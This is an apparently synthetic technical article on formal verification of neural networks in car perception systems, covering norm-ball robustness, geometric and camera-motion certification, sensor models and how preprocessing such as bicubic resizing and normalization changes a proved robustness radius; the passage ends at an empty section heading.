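# Verifying a neural network in isolation and verifying the deployed perception and control system

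## What does a network verifier prove, and what surrounds the network in use?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove how a trained neural network behaves. A test checks the network's answers on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input in a set. Many of the field's examples come from cars and aircraft, because engineers want to use networks there to recognise objects in camera images or choose evasive turns, and an error can kill people. In a car, a camera and several stages of image processing produce the network's input, and other software turns its output into steering and braking. The proof covers only the network, usually in an idealised mathematical form, so how much it establishes about the car depends on the parts around the network.

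### The property

Verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, treat a neural network as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$, which takes $n$ real numbers and returns $m$. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one per class. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. The function $f$ is a chain of layers, most of which multiply their input by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector, with a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. We call $f$, defined over the real numbers, the *abstract network*, and the program that runs on the car's computer the *deployed network*.

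A specification names a set of inputs $D$ and a set of acceptable outputs $P$, and requires that every $x$ in $D$ gives $f(x)$ in $P$:

$$x\in D \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\in P.$$

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, put every safety property in their benchmark into this form. Engineers can sometimes write $D$ and $P$ from knowledge of the task, as with ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Their five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe one property as requiring that the network not answer "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

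Camera images are harder, since nobody can write down the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian. The usual substitute is *local robustness*. One takes a single image $x^*$ that the network classifies correctly and asks that every image close to it receive the same class. In the notation of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, the input set is

$$D_{\epsilon,p}(x^*)=\{x:\|x-x^*\|_p\le\epsilon\},$$

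and the property is

$$\forall x\in D_{\epsilon,p}(x^*),\ \forall i:\quad f(x)_y - f(x)_i \ge 0,\qquad y=\arg\max_i f(x^*)_i .$$

Here $y$ is the class of the reference image, $f(x)_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures distance. With $p=\infty$, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. The set $D$ is a *norm ball* with radius $\epsilon$. The *margin* is the smallest amount by which the score of $y$ exceeds the score of any other class anywhere in the ball. If the margin is positive, the network is robust on that ball.

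The radii are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with $\epsilon=1/255$, which lets each colour value of each pixel move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even so, the ball around a 32 × 32 colour image contains roughly $3^{3072}$, or $10^{1465}$, distinct 8-bit images, too many for any test campaign to try.

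### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an $x$ in $D$ whose output falls outside $P$. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, the property is proved. If it lacks the time or precision to decide, it returns "unknown".

*Bound propagation* computes bounds on the network's output for the whole set $D$ at once. Suppose a toy network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and a lead of $1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't prove that the lead is always positive. The true minimum is 0.5 because the two terms are never positive together, but interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each term separately. *Branch and bound* splits the input range and bounds the lead on each part. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the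 second term is zero, so the lead is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound, which proves the property for the whole range. Practical tools get tighter bounds by propagating linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals, and they split on individual neurons as well as on inputs.

Other verifiers pass the entire question to a general-purpose solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula over arithmetic has a solution. A mixed-integer solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a 0-or-1 variable can record whether a ReLU is on or off. Fifty undecided ReLUs allow $2^{50}$ on/off combinations. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance.

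The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combined linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. That rate is high, but it depends on which problems people submit. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers whose training was meant to make proofs possible, and 2,994 questions were still open after 1,000 seconds each. For one CIFAR-10 network (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 × 32 images), 66% of test images had both a correct answer and a proof at radius 2/255. The share was 35% for a network of the same design trained for radius 8/255.

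A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it proves every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete. One that searches for counterexamples and reports "proved" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but not sound. Soundness matters more for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects this by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the thirteen tools nevertheless had at least one result in the category "incorrect or missing counterexample", which is not a count of false proofs. Agate, the tool with by far the most entries, had a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Because verifiers, like other software, have bugs, some benchmarks include problems whose answers the organisers already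 know.

Soundness is usually defined with respect to the abstract network. *Practical soundness* is a stronger requirement that refers to the deployed network.

### One camera frame in a car

Suppose a car with a front camera approaches a pedestrian. Light passes through the lens onto a sensor whose cells each record one colour. An image processor fills in each cell's missing colours, corrects the colours and applies a brightness curve. In openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance program, the result is a frame in YUV NV12 format, according to AI-HPC's guide.

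TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops the open-source driving system Autoware, describes the next step, preprocessing, for a small object detector in its slide deck *Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化*. The software shrinks the frame from 1920 × 1280 pixels to 960 × 608, pads the edges to keep the proportions, and reorders the numbers so that each colour forms its own plane. Preprocessing took 5 milliseconds, running the network took 11, and filtering its output took about 1. Some detectors also need normalization. With the settings in Autoware Foundation's *autoware tensorrt rtmdet*, the software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour value and divides by a fixed spread, so the numbers that enter the network run from about −2 to 2.6 instead of from 0 to 255.

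The network that runs in use differs from the one a verifier analyses. Verifiers read a network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. Autoware's lidar and camera-lidar detectors also start from an ONNX file, but on first launch Autoware uses Nvidia's TensorRT compiler to turn that file into a program specific to one type of graphics processor and one version of TensorRT. The camera detector documented in TIER IV's *autoware tensorrt yolox* uses 8-bit integers by default. Replacing floating-point numbers with such low-bit integers is called *quantization*.

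The detector's raw output holds thousands of candidate boxes, most of them not useful. Post-processing drops every box that scores below a threshold, 0.35 by default. It then applies *non-maximum suppression* (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Overlap is measured by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the default limit is 0.7.

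A flat box in an image doesn't show how far away the object is, so a further step must locate the object in space, for instance with lidar. The tracker then matches objects across frames, gives each an identity and estimates its velocity, and a prediction module extends its path into the future, as in Autoware's *reference implementation*. The planner combines these predictions with a map and the car's own position, speed and acceleration, and a controller turns the plan into commands. DESOSA 2020's *from vision to architecture* (2020) traces openpilot's code to the last software step, which writes messages to the CAN bus, the shared wiring that a car's electronic units use to communicate. When the brakes slow the car, they also change what appears in the next frame.

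| Stage | Symbol | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and sensor | $C$ | grid of raw integers, one colour per cell |
| Image processing | $I$ | colour frame of 8-bit integers (in Autoware, `Image`) |
| Resizing, normalization | $g$ | array of floating-point numbers |
| Deployed network | $r$ | array of raw scores and box coordinates |
| Thresholding and NMS | $h$ | list of 2D boxes with class and score (`DetectedObjectsWithFeature`) |
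| Placement in space, tracking, prediction | $T$ | 3D objects with identity, velocity and predicted path (`PredictedObjects`) |
| Planner and controller | $K$ | steering and braking commands, then CAN messages |
| Vehicle and surroundings | $W$ | the next scene |

Leaving aside the tracker's stored data and the planner's other inputs, the command $u$ that follows from a scene $s$ is a composition of functions, which one reads from right to left:

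$$u=(K\circ T\circ h\circ \boxed{f}\circ g\circ I\circ C)(s),\qquad s_{\text{next}}=W(s,u).$$

The box marks the one function that the verifier analysed. In the car, $r$ stands in its place.

What falls inside the box depends partly on how the network was exported. In Autoware's lidar and camera-lidar detectors, preprocessing and NMS run outside the ONNX file. According to *tensorrt_yolox*, a forked copy of the camera detector's documentation, some exported files include NMS with fixed thresholds, so a verifier that reads such a file would have to handle a different function. Not every car has all these stages. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) attributes openpilot's success to its end-to-end design, in which one network predicts the car's future path directly from images. In that design, the boxed function does much of what $h$, $T$ and the planner would otherwise do,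 which makes it harder to decide what $P$ should be.

### Where the guarantee can be lost

Suppose a sound verifier has proved that $f(x)$ is in $P$ for every $x$ in $D$. The engineers want to show that the car does not hit a pedestrian in any scene $s$ from the set $S$ of conditions in which it may drive. To derive this requirement from the proof, they need three more statements.

1. Every scene in $S$ produces an input in the verified set: $g(I(C(s)))\in D$.
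2. The deployed network also satisfies the specification: $r(x)\in P$ for every $x\in D$ that the computer can represent.
3. If the network's output lies in $P$ on every frame, the car does not hit a pedestrian.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Cordeiro and colleagues give a similar decomposition for programs in general. They prove a property of the network, show that it implies a property of the network together with its input and output conversions, and then show that this second property implies a property of the whole program. They treat the difference between $f$ and the running code separately.

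If statement 1 fails, there is an *input gap*, meaning that the verified set misses real inputs. Specifications for image networks usually cover small regions around the images in a dataset, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. A new frame from the road may lie outside all of those regions. Some benchmarks describe physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but the sets remain small. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, concerns camera movement in indoor robotics, with example ranges of 0.00025 degrees of rotation and a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in under a microsecond.

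Cordeiro and colleagues call a failure of statement 2 an *implementation gap*. Computers round, and the result depends on the number format and the order of operations. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. The competition's referees face the same problem with counterexamples close to the boundary, because two correct programs for one network can disagree about them. Ladner and colleagues therefore fixed one version of the software that executes the networks, and they do not penalise a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to $10^{-4}$. If no score of $r$ differs from the corresponding score of $f$ by more than $\eta$ anywhere in $D$, the lead of the correct class can shrink by at most $2\eta$. The guarantee therefore carries over to $r$ if the margin is above $2\eta$, but a proof about $f$ alone does not give a value for $\eta$.

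When statement 3 fails, there is a *requirement gap*, even if the proof and the implementation are perfect. The competition's object-detection benchmark illustrates this. Its network is a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, about 1/200 of the pixel count in TIER IV's example, and returns five candidate boxes for each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the right object with a sufficient score. This rules out a complete miss in the raw output, but not extra boxes for objects that are not there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. It also doesn't cover what NMS then does with the correct box. The ACAS Xu property has a similar limit, because a network that never outputs "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder may still advise a turn in the wrong direction. Deciding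 whether the aircraft stays clear requires analysing the *closed loop*, in which each output changes the next input. To connect any of these results to a claim that a vehicle is safe, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, in which the proof about the network is one item.

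## Does a proof about pixels cover changes in the scene and the camera?

A norm ball allows each pixel to vary slightly and independently of the others, which resembles faint sensor noise but little else that happens to an image on the road. It does not describe the changes between one frame and the next, when a car's camera moves, the light changes, and rain or dirt may land on the lens.

| Change | Effect on the pixels | Numbers needed to describe it |
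|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | contents move, with perspective | six: three positions, three angles |
| Lighting | values scale and shift | two, if the light changes evenly |
| Motion blur | neighbouring values mix | direction and length of the smear |
| Rain | streaks, low contrast, smeared patches | no agreed short list |
| Dirt, occlusion | a region takes unrelated values | position, size and shade of the patch |
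| Stickers | the object itself looks different | as many as the print has dots |
| Lens distortion | straight lines bend | a few lens coefficients |
| Sensor noise | each value jitters separately | one per value |

### A lane line and a norm ball

Suppose a lane line of brightness 1.0 lies on asphalt of brightness 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The car drifts, and the line moves one pixel to the right in the image. Pixels at its right edge rise from 0.2 to 1.0, and pixels at its left edge fall from 1.0 to 0.2. Each changes by 0.8, or 204 of 255 grey levels. The new image is far outside a ball with a radius of 8 levels, though a driver would hardly notice the difference.

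If the line moves by a fraction $\delta$ of a pixel, the edge pixels mix line and asphalt, and their values change by $0.8\,\delta$. The ball therefore covers movements of up to 0.039 pixels. For a camera that spreads 60 degrees over 1920 pixels, this corresponds to turning the camera by slightly more than a thousandth of a degree.

A larger radius doesn't help. At 0.4 the ball contains a uniformly grey image, because the line can darken to 0.6 while the asphalt brightens to 0.6. No network should report a lane line in that image, so the robustness property is false for every correct network long before the radius reaches 0.8. Other changes also move the image outside the small ball. Cutting the light by 30% lowers the line by about 76 levels, and a defective sensor cell can hold one pixel at 0 or 255 whatever the scene. Attackers can also change the scene itself. In *T2I-Based Physical-World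 Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a recognition system classifies as traffic signs. The patterns succeeded 83.3% of the time on average over varied distances, angles and lighting. Verifying the ball around a photograph of a stop sign doesn't rule out the network mistaking a billboard for a stop sign.

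The ball is also too large in another sense, since most of its images are ones no camera would take. At a radius of 8 levels, the ball around a 32 × 32 colour image holds about $10^{3780}$ images. A thousand settings for each of the six numbers that fix a camera's position and direction give only $10^{18}$ combinations. A random image from the ball differs from the original by about 5 levels at every value, in dark and bright areas alike, and the differences at neighbouring pixels are unrelated. But sensor noise varies with the amount of light, and the image processor fills in missing colours from nearby cells, which makes errors in neighbouring pixels correlated.

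The points in the ball where networks fail are even more artificial. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered images of traffic signs with a standard pixel-level attack, then randomly changed the perspective, brightness and resolution. After these changes, 89.75% of the successful attacks no longer worked, but only 3.6% stopped working when the attack was designed to survive such changes. Most failures that a verifier finds in a norm ball may therefore never reach the network through a real camera, although a deliberate attacker can look for those that do. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two criticisms in terms of the attacker: the ball is too weak an assumption because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong because it gives them control of every pixel.

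### Describing the change with a few numbers

Instead of bounding the pixels, one can bound the physical cause. Let $\kappa$ be a short list of parameters, such as a rotation angle, let $B$ be the range they may take, and let $g_x(\kappa)$ be the image that results when the change $\kappa$ acts on the original image $x$. The specification becomes

$$\forall \kappa\in B:\quad f(g_x(\kappa))\in P .$$

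The function $g_x$ acts as an extra layer, often called a *semantic perturbation layer*, in front of the network, so the verifier's input is a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

Brightness and contrast are the easiest case. Here $g_x(a,b)=a\,x+b$, where $a$ scales every pixel and $b$ shifts it. Since $x$ is a constant, this is an ordinary linear layer with two inputs. The result must stay between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs can clip it exactly, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$. The guarantee is deterministic, the range can include the 30% dimming that moved the lane line outside the ball, and the method works on any network the verifier can otherwise handle. A fade from a sharp image to a blurred copy is also linear, although it isn't quite the same as varying the length of the blur.

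Rotation and translation are harder to verify because the contents of the image move between pixels. To fill one pixel of the rotated image, software works out where that pixel came from in the original. That point usually falls between four pixels, so the software averages their values, giving closer pixels more weight. This is called bilinear interpolation. It makes the pixel's value a curved function of the rotation angle, but efficient verifiers need straight-line bounds.

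In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) compute such bounds in three steps. Their tool, Super-DeepG, comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA.

1. The tool computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles. It picks the straight line $\underline a\theta+\underline b$ that stays at or below all the samples with the smallest average gap, and a similar line above them.
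2. It computes a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between the true value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range, of width $w$, into $N$ equal parts and evaluates the gap at each midpoint $\theta_i$. The lower line may be wrong between samples, so the tool shifts it by

$$\underline\delta=\min_i\, r(\theta_i)-\frac{L\,w}{2N}.$$

The shifted line is a valid lower bound at every angle, and the same procedure gives an upper bound.

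Suppose a one-pixel-wide lane line shifts sideways by $s$, between −0.5 and 0.5 pixels, and the pixel it crosses has brightness $1-0.8|s|$. Samples at the two ends both give 0.6, so a flat upper bound of 0.6 fits them, but the true brightness reaches 1.0 in the middle. Brightness changes by at most 0.8 per pixel of movement, and no position is more than 0.5 pixels from a sample, so the brightness can exceed the sampled values by at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The correction raises the bound by that amount, which makes it valid.

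With these bounds, Cohen and colleagues certified 65 of 100 CIFAR-10 images for every rotation between −10 and 10 degrees. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly without rotation. Certification took 1.9 seconds per image. The network has three convolutional and two linear layers, with about 670,000 weights. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, they certified 18% of images for every rotation up to 5 degrees either way, while 59% were classified correctly without rotation.

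Super-DeepG's main advance on older work is speed. DeepG, which introduced the approach in 2019, took 211 seconds to verify a handwritten digit that Super-DeepG verified in 0.4 seconds. Tools such as Semantify-NN (2020) and FGV bound every sine, product and maximum separately, which is fast but gives loose bounds. On the same CIFAR-10 network, FGV never certified more than 23% of images, even when Cohen and colleagues cut the range into pieces of two millionths of a degree. FGV did much better on networks trained for it, where it tied with Super-DeepG at about 63%.

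### When the camera itself moves

Rotating a flat image corresponds to a camera that rolls about its viewing axis. A car's camera also turns left and right (yaw), tips up and down (pitch) and moves forward, all of which change the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the three-step method to these motions for flat objects such as traffic signs, road markings and runways. Two photographs of one flat surface differ by a *homography*, a 3 × 3 matrix

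$$H=K\Big(R-\tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}.$$

$K$ contains the camera's focal length and image centre, $R$ is its rotation, $t$ is its displacement, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the surface. Multiplying a pixel's position by $H$ and dividing by the third coordinate of the result gives its new position. The division makes distant things look smaller and the pixel curves harder to bound.

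The formula assumes that the camera is an ideal pinhole camera with lens distortion already corrected, and that nothing blocks the view of the surface as the camera moves. If the camera only rotates, $t$ is zero and the scene does not have to be flat.

The share of images that can be certified drops sharply when the motion involves perspective. On CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 69% of images for rolls from 0 to 5 degrees, but only 10% for the same range of pitch and 7% for yaw. For handwritten digits, the share under yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 and zero at 10. They certified no traffic sign images for any of the six motions, but 178 of the runs in these experiments timed out, so the zero doesn't mean that every image has a counterexample. They also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, and certified it on 16% of test images for movements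 of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Its developers had not trained it for robustness, so these figures are better evidence about ordinary networks than about the best that training could achieve. The experiments also varied one motion at a time, whereas a braking car pitches and moves forward at the same time.

The MetaRoom benchmark, with its hundredth-of-a-millimetre camera movements, uses a cruder encoding. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers project a dense 3D point cloud of a room into the moving camera and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These separate ranges don't capture how pixels change together. When a one-pixel-wide lane line moves over by one pixel, its old position darkens as its new one brightens, but separate ranges also allow both positions to be dark, which erases the line. Bounds that depend on the shift $s$ rule this out.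 The benchmark's networks have four or six layers and take images of 32 × 56 pixels. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same design a year earlier.

### Larger networks, weaker guarantees

All the results so far come from networks much smaller than a modern image classifier. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) extends verification to ResNet152, which has about 60 million weights, and to vision transformers and video networks. Its method, H²V, runs the network at chosen settings of the transformation parameters and searches for the setting with the worst result, without analysing the network's interior. The search follows a curve that winds through the whole parameter range, which reduces a search over several parameters to a search over one.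 A limit on how fast the output can change along the curve bounds the output between the tested points.

H²V estimates this limit during its search, and if the estimate is too low, the search can stop at a local minimum and report a false proof. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the method is sound, and they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks outside those conditions. That is good evidence for a testing tool, but Cohen and colleagues require deterministic guarantees, so they classify the method as unsound and exclude it from their comparison.

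Other methods accept a probabilistic guarantee. In *randomized smoothing*, a program runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the majority answer. It then uses statistics to establish, typically with at least 99.9% confidence, that this answer would stay the same for changes to the image within a certain range. The guarantee covers only the majority answer, so it holds in use only if the car takes a majority answer in the same way. Hu and colleagues applied smoothing to camera motion in 2022, and a 2024 version works pixel by pixel. According to Durand and colleagues, these methods require a point cloud of the scene.

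*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) covers camera offsets closer to ordinary mounting errors, up to 1 degree of rotation about each axis and 1 millimetre of movement along each. The robot in the study acts directly on camera images. The experimenters draw offsets at random from this range, calibrate a bound on some of them and test it on others. The bound then holds with a chosen probability for a new offset drawn the same way. That probability does not apply to a camera that a mechanic has mounted at one extreme of the range, because its offset is not a random draw and stays the same on every trip.

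Nobody has a formula like the homography for rain, snow or dusk, but a *generative model*, a second network that turns a few numbers into an image, can be used instead. The input set is then every image that the generator produces from a given range of those numbers. In a related approach, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) attached a network that encodes complex changes and verified the combination. Durand and colleagues call this very efficient but note that it modifies the network under analysis. The proof can be deterministic, but its range is in the generator's internal units, not in millimetres of rain per hour, and it covers only the rain that the generator can produce. Mangal and colleagues raise a similar objection to using a second network to judge whether two images mean the same, since an attacker might fool both networks. Generators also stand in for the camera in the analysis of whole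 control loops.

| Work | Change | Guarantee | Network | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | flat rotation, ±10° | deterministic | 5 layers, CIFAR-10 | 65% |
| Cohen and colleagues | flat rotation, ±5° | deterministic | 2024 competition network, TinyImageNet | 18% |
| Durand and colleagues | yaw, 0 to 5° | deterministic | competition network, CIFAR-10 | 7% |
| Durand and colleagues | camera rotation, 1° | deterministic | runway classifier | 1% |
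| Zhang and colleagues | geometric changes | sound under stated conditions | up to ResNet152 | not comparable |

The shares come from different networks and ranges, so they do not rank the tools.

### What a sensor model adds

The methods above mostly transform a finished image. A *sensor model* instead starts with the light that reaches the camera and describes how the hardware turns it into numbers. It models exposure by scaling the light, then clipping the values wherever the sensor saturates. Clipping destroys information, so a verifier that brightens or darkens a finished photograph cannot restore the detail that a low sun has washed out.

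*RobustVLA* (2025), which tests robots that act on images and instructions, uses Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a deterministic proof over a bounded input set cannot cover all of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 levels, a norm ball of radius 8 cuts it off at four standard deviations. A single value exceeds that limit only about six times in 100,000, but a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If they vary independently, about 18% of images have at least one value beyond the limit, and a proof for the ball does not cover those images, even though noise is the kind of change that a norm ball fits best. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) uses noise that depends on the signal, so the cut-off would have to differ between bright and dark regions.

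Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which reads the rows one after another, so the camera can move while it captures a frame. If a full readout takes 20 milliseconds while the car turns at 20 degrees a second, the camera's direction changes by 0.4 degrees between the first row and the last. On the 60-degree camera described earlier, an upright pole would lean by about 12 pixels. A model that applies a single homography to the frame assumes one camera position throughout, so it does not cover that image.

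Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, needs a different kind of model. A norm ball around a lidar point cloud allows each point to move slightly but doesn't allow any to disappear. In rain, some pulses never come back, and others reflect off droplets a few metres away. A specification that lets any 10 of 1,000 returns disappear has to cover about $10^{23}$ combinations, even without errors in the distances.

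With such a model, a proof shows that the network behaves correctly on every image the model can produce. It doesn't show that the car's real images are among them, which has to be checked empirically. Even small modelling choices can affect the result. When a camera turns, new scenery enters at the edge of the frame, and the software has to fill in that region. Durand and colleagues tested two ways of doing so, neither of which matches what a real camera would see. With black pixels, 34% of CIFAR-10 images were certifiable for yaw up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 42% with a mirrored copy of the image's border.

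Durand and colleagues checked their formulas numerically by sampling the pixel curves finely, which tests the mathematics but not the camera. Sitawarin and colleagues compared a simple image model with photographs, but their aim was to test attacks. In software, 95.5% of their altered traffic signs fooled the classifier under random changes in perspective, brightness and resolution. They then printed two of the signs and drove towards them at about 10 miles per hour with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier was fooled in 95.74% of the frames where the detector picked out a sign. The rate for altered logos in the same road test was only 56.6%. The match for traffic signs is encouraging, but it concerns an average over frames, and a proof needs every real frame to fall inside the modelled set.

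One could test that directly by photographing a scene from many known positions, finding the model's closest image to each photograph and recording the largest remaining difference, $\varepsilon$. The verifier would then analyse the set

$$D=\{\,g_x(\kappa)+e:\ \kappa\in B,\ \|e\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

which surrounds each modelled image with a small norm ball to absorb the model's error. The demands on the model are severe. If it places the lane line wrongly by a tenth of a pixel, the edge pixels are already off by 20 levels. A finite set of photographs also cannot prove that $\varepsilon$ holds for every frame, so this part of the argument stays statistical.

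### Why norm balls remain useful

That construction shows that norm balls are worth keeping partly because they can cover small errors nobody has modelled. Mangal and colleagues defend them more broadly because they are exactly defined. There is no exact definition of "images that mean the same to a person" and, in their view, there cannot be one that a verifier could use. Methods for rotation also reuse the same techniques, with bounds on the angle instead of the pixels.

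They also prove a guarantee about *verified robust accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies on a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$. If images of different classes are always at least $2\epsilon$ apart and no true label changes within a ball, accuracy under any perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ cannot fall below the verified robust accuracy. For example, the images with and without the lane line differ by 0.8, so the condition can hold up to a radius of 0.4, the radius at which the blank grey image appeared. Engineers estimate the score from a finite test set, which adds sampling error, and the result applies only to images like those in that set.

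Norm balls are also easier to compare. A radius of 8/255 means the same thing for every network with the same input format, whereas the effect of five degrees of yaw depends on the camera's focal length. Durand and colleagues had to estimate the focal length for datasets that didn't include it.

Finally, checking norm balls identifies fragile networks with little computation. The traffic sign networks that received no camera-motion certificates had already done badly on ordinary norm balls in the competition. It is much less safe to infer from good norm-ball results that a network is robust to camera motion. Durand and colleagues' digit and CIFAR-10 networks had been trained against pixel attacks, yet they were less robust to pitch, yaw and forward movement than to the norm-ball perturbations of an earlier competition.

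## What do resizing and other preprocessing do to a robustness guarantee?

The norm balls and camera movements described so far apply to an image that already has the network's resolution and number scale. A car's camera produces larger frames with a different number scale, and preprocessing converts them. This conversion can amplify a small change in the camera image, so a radius proved at the network's input may correspond to a smaller radius at the camera.

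### Converting the radius

Let $x^*$ be the camera image and $g$ the preprocessing. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network gives the right class for every input within $r$ of $g(x^*)$. Suppose also that $g$ never enlarges the largest pixel change by more than a factor $K$:

$$\|g(x)-g(x^*)\|_\infty\le K\,\|x-x^*\|_\infty .$$

The proof covers any camera image $x$ that differs from $x^*$ by at most $r/K$ at every pixel, because the network's input then changes by at most $r$ and stays inside the verified ball.

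When each output value is a weighted sum of input values, $K$ is the largest sum of absolute weights for any output. When operations are applied in sequence, their factors multiply.

| Operation | What it does | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | fills in each cell's missing colours | 1 for plain averaging, more if it sharpens |
| Tone mapping | applies a brightness curve | the steepest slope: 12.9 for the standard sRGB curve, in the darkest areas |
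| JPEG compression | rounds frequency components | no finite value |
| YUV to RGB | turns one brightness and two colour values into red, green and blue | 2.77 with JPEG's formula |
| Cropping, colour order | selects or reorders values | 1 |
| Resizing | takes weighted sums of nearby pixels | 1 for averaging, more for bicubic |
| Normalization | subtracts a mean, divides by a spread $\sigma$ | $1/\sigma$ |
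| Rounding | returns to whole grey levels | no finite value |

Bicubic interpolation, a common way to resize images, shows how the factor arises. It computes each new pixel from four neighbours along each axis. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, give a formula for the weight of a neighbour at distance $d$, which simplifies to

$$w(d)=\begin{cases}1-(3+\alpha)\,d^2+(2+\alpha)\,d^3 & \text{if } d\le 1\\ \alpha\,(d-1)(d-2)^2 & \text{if } 1<d\le 2\\ 0 & \text{if } d>2.\end{cases}$$

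A point halfway between two pixels has neighbours at distances 1/2 and 3/2 on both sides. With $\alpha=-0.5$, the four weights are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 1.25. If the two inner pixels brighten by one level and the two outer ones darken by one, the new pixel brightens by 1.25 levels. In two dimensions the weights along the two axes multiply, so $K=1.25^2=1.5625$, and a proved radius of 2 grey levels shrinks to 1.28.

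The factor per axis is largest halfway between two input pixels, where it is $1+|\alpha|/2$. Parmar and colleagues list −0.5, −0.75 and −1.0 as common choices for $\alpha$. With −0.75 the radius of 2 levels shrinks to 1.06, and with −1.0 to 0.89, which doesn't cover even a one-level change in an 8-bit camera image. The word "bicubic" in a specification therefore doesn't determine the guarantee. The documentation of the ONNX format's *Resize* operation gives −0.75 as the default, which the machine-learning framework PyTorch also uses, and mentions −0.5 for some cases in TensorFlow, another framework.

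Rounding has no finite $K$ because 0.499 becomes 0 and 0.501 becomes 1. It does no harm if the proved radius is a whole number of grey levels and halves always round up. With a radius of 2, for example, two values at most 2 apart round to whole numbers at most 2 apart. JPEG, which rounds the frequency components of each 8 × 8 block of pixels, is harder to deal with. If it records a block's average brightness only to the nearest 2 levels, an arbitrarily small change can shift all 64 pixels by 2 levels, which is the whole radius.

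### A radius in the wrong units

A simpler mistake is to forget that normalization rescales the perturbation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical standard deviation for one colour channel is $\sigma=0.225$, and normalization divides by it, so $K=1/0.225=4.44$. To cover a change of 2 grey levels at the camera, the verifier needs a radius of $4.44\times 2/255=0.035$ at the normalized input.

Suppose an engineer enters 2/255 there instead. This radius converts back to $0.225\times 2=0.45$ grey levels. An 8-bit image can only change in whole levels, so the original is the only possible camera image in the ball. Running the network once on that image would establish the same result. The mistake also raises the share of images that the verifier certifies, so the results look better than they should and nobody has a reason to check the units.

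### When the car preprocesses differently

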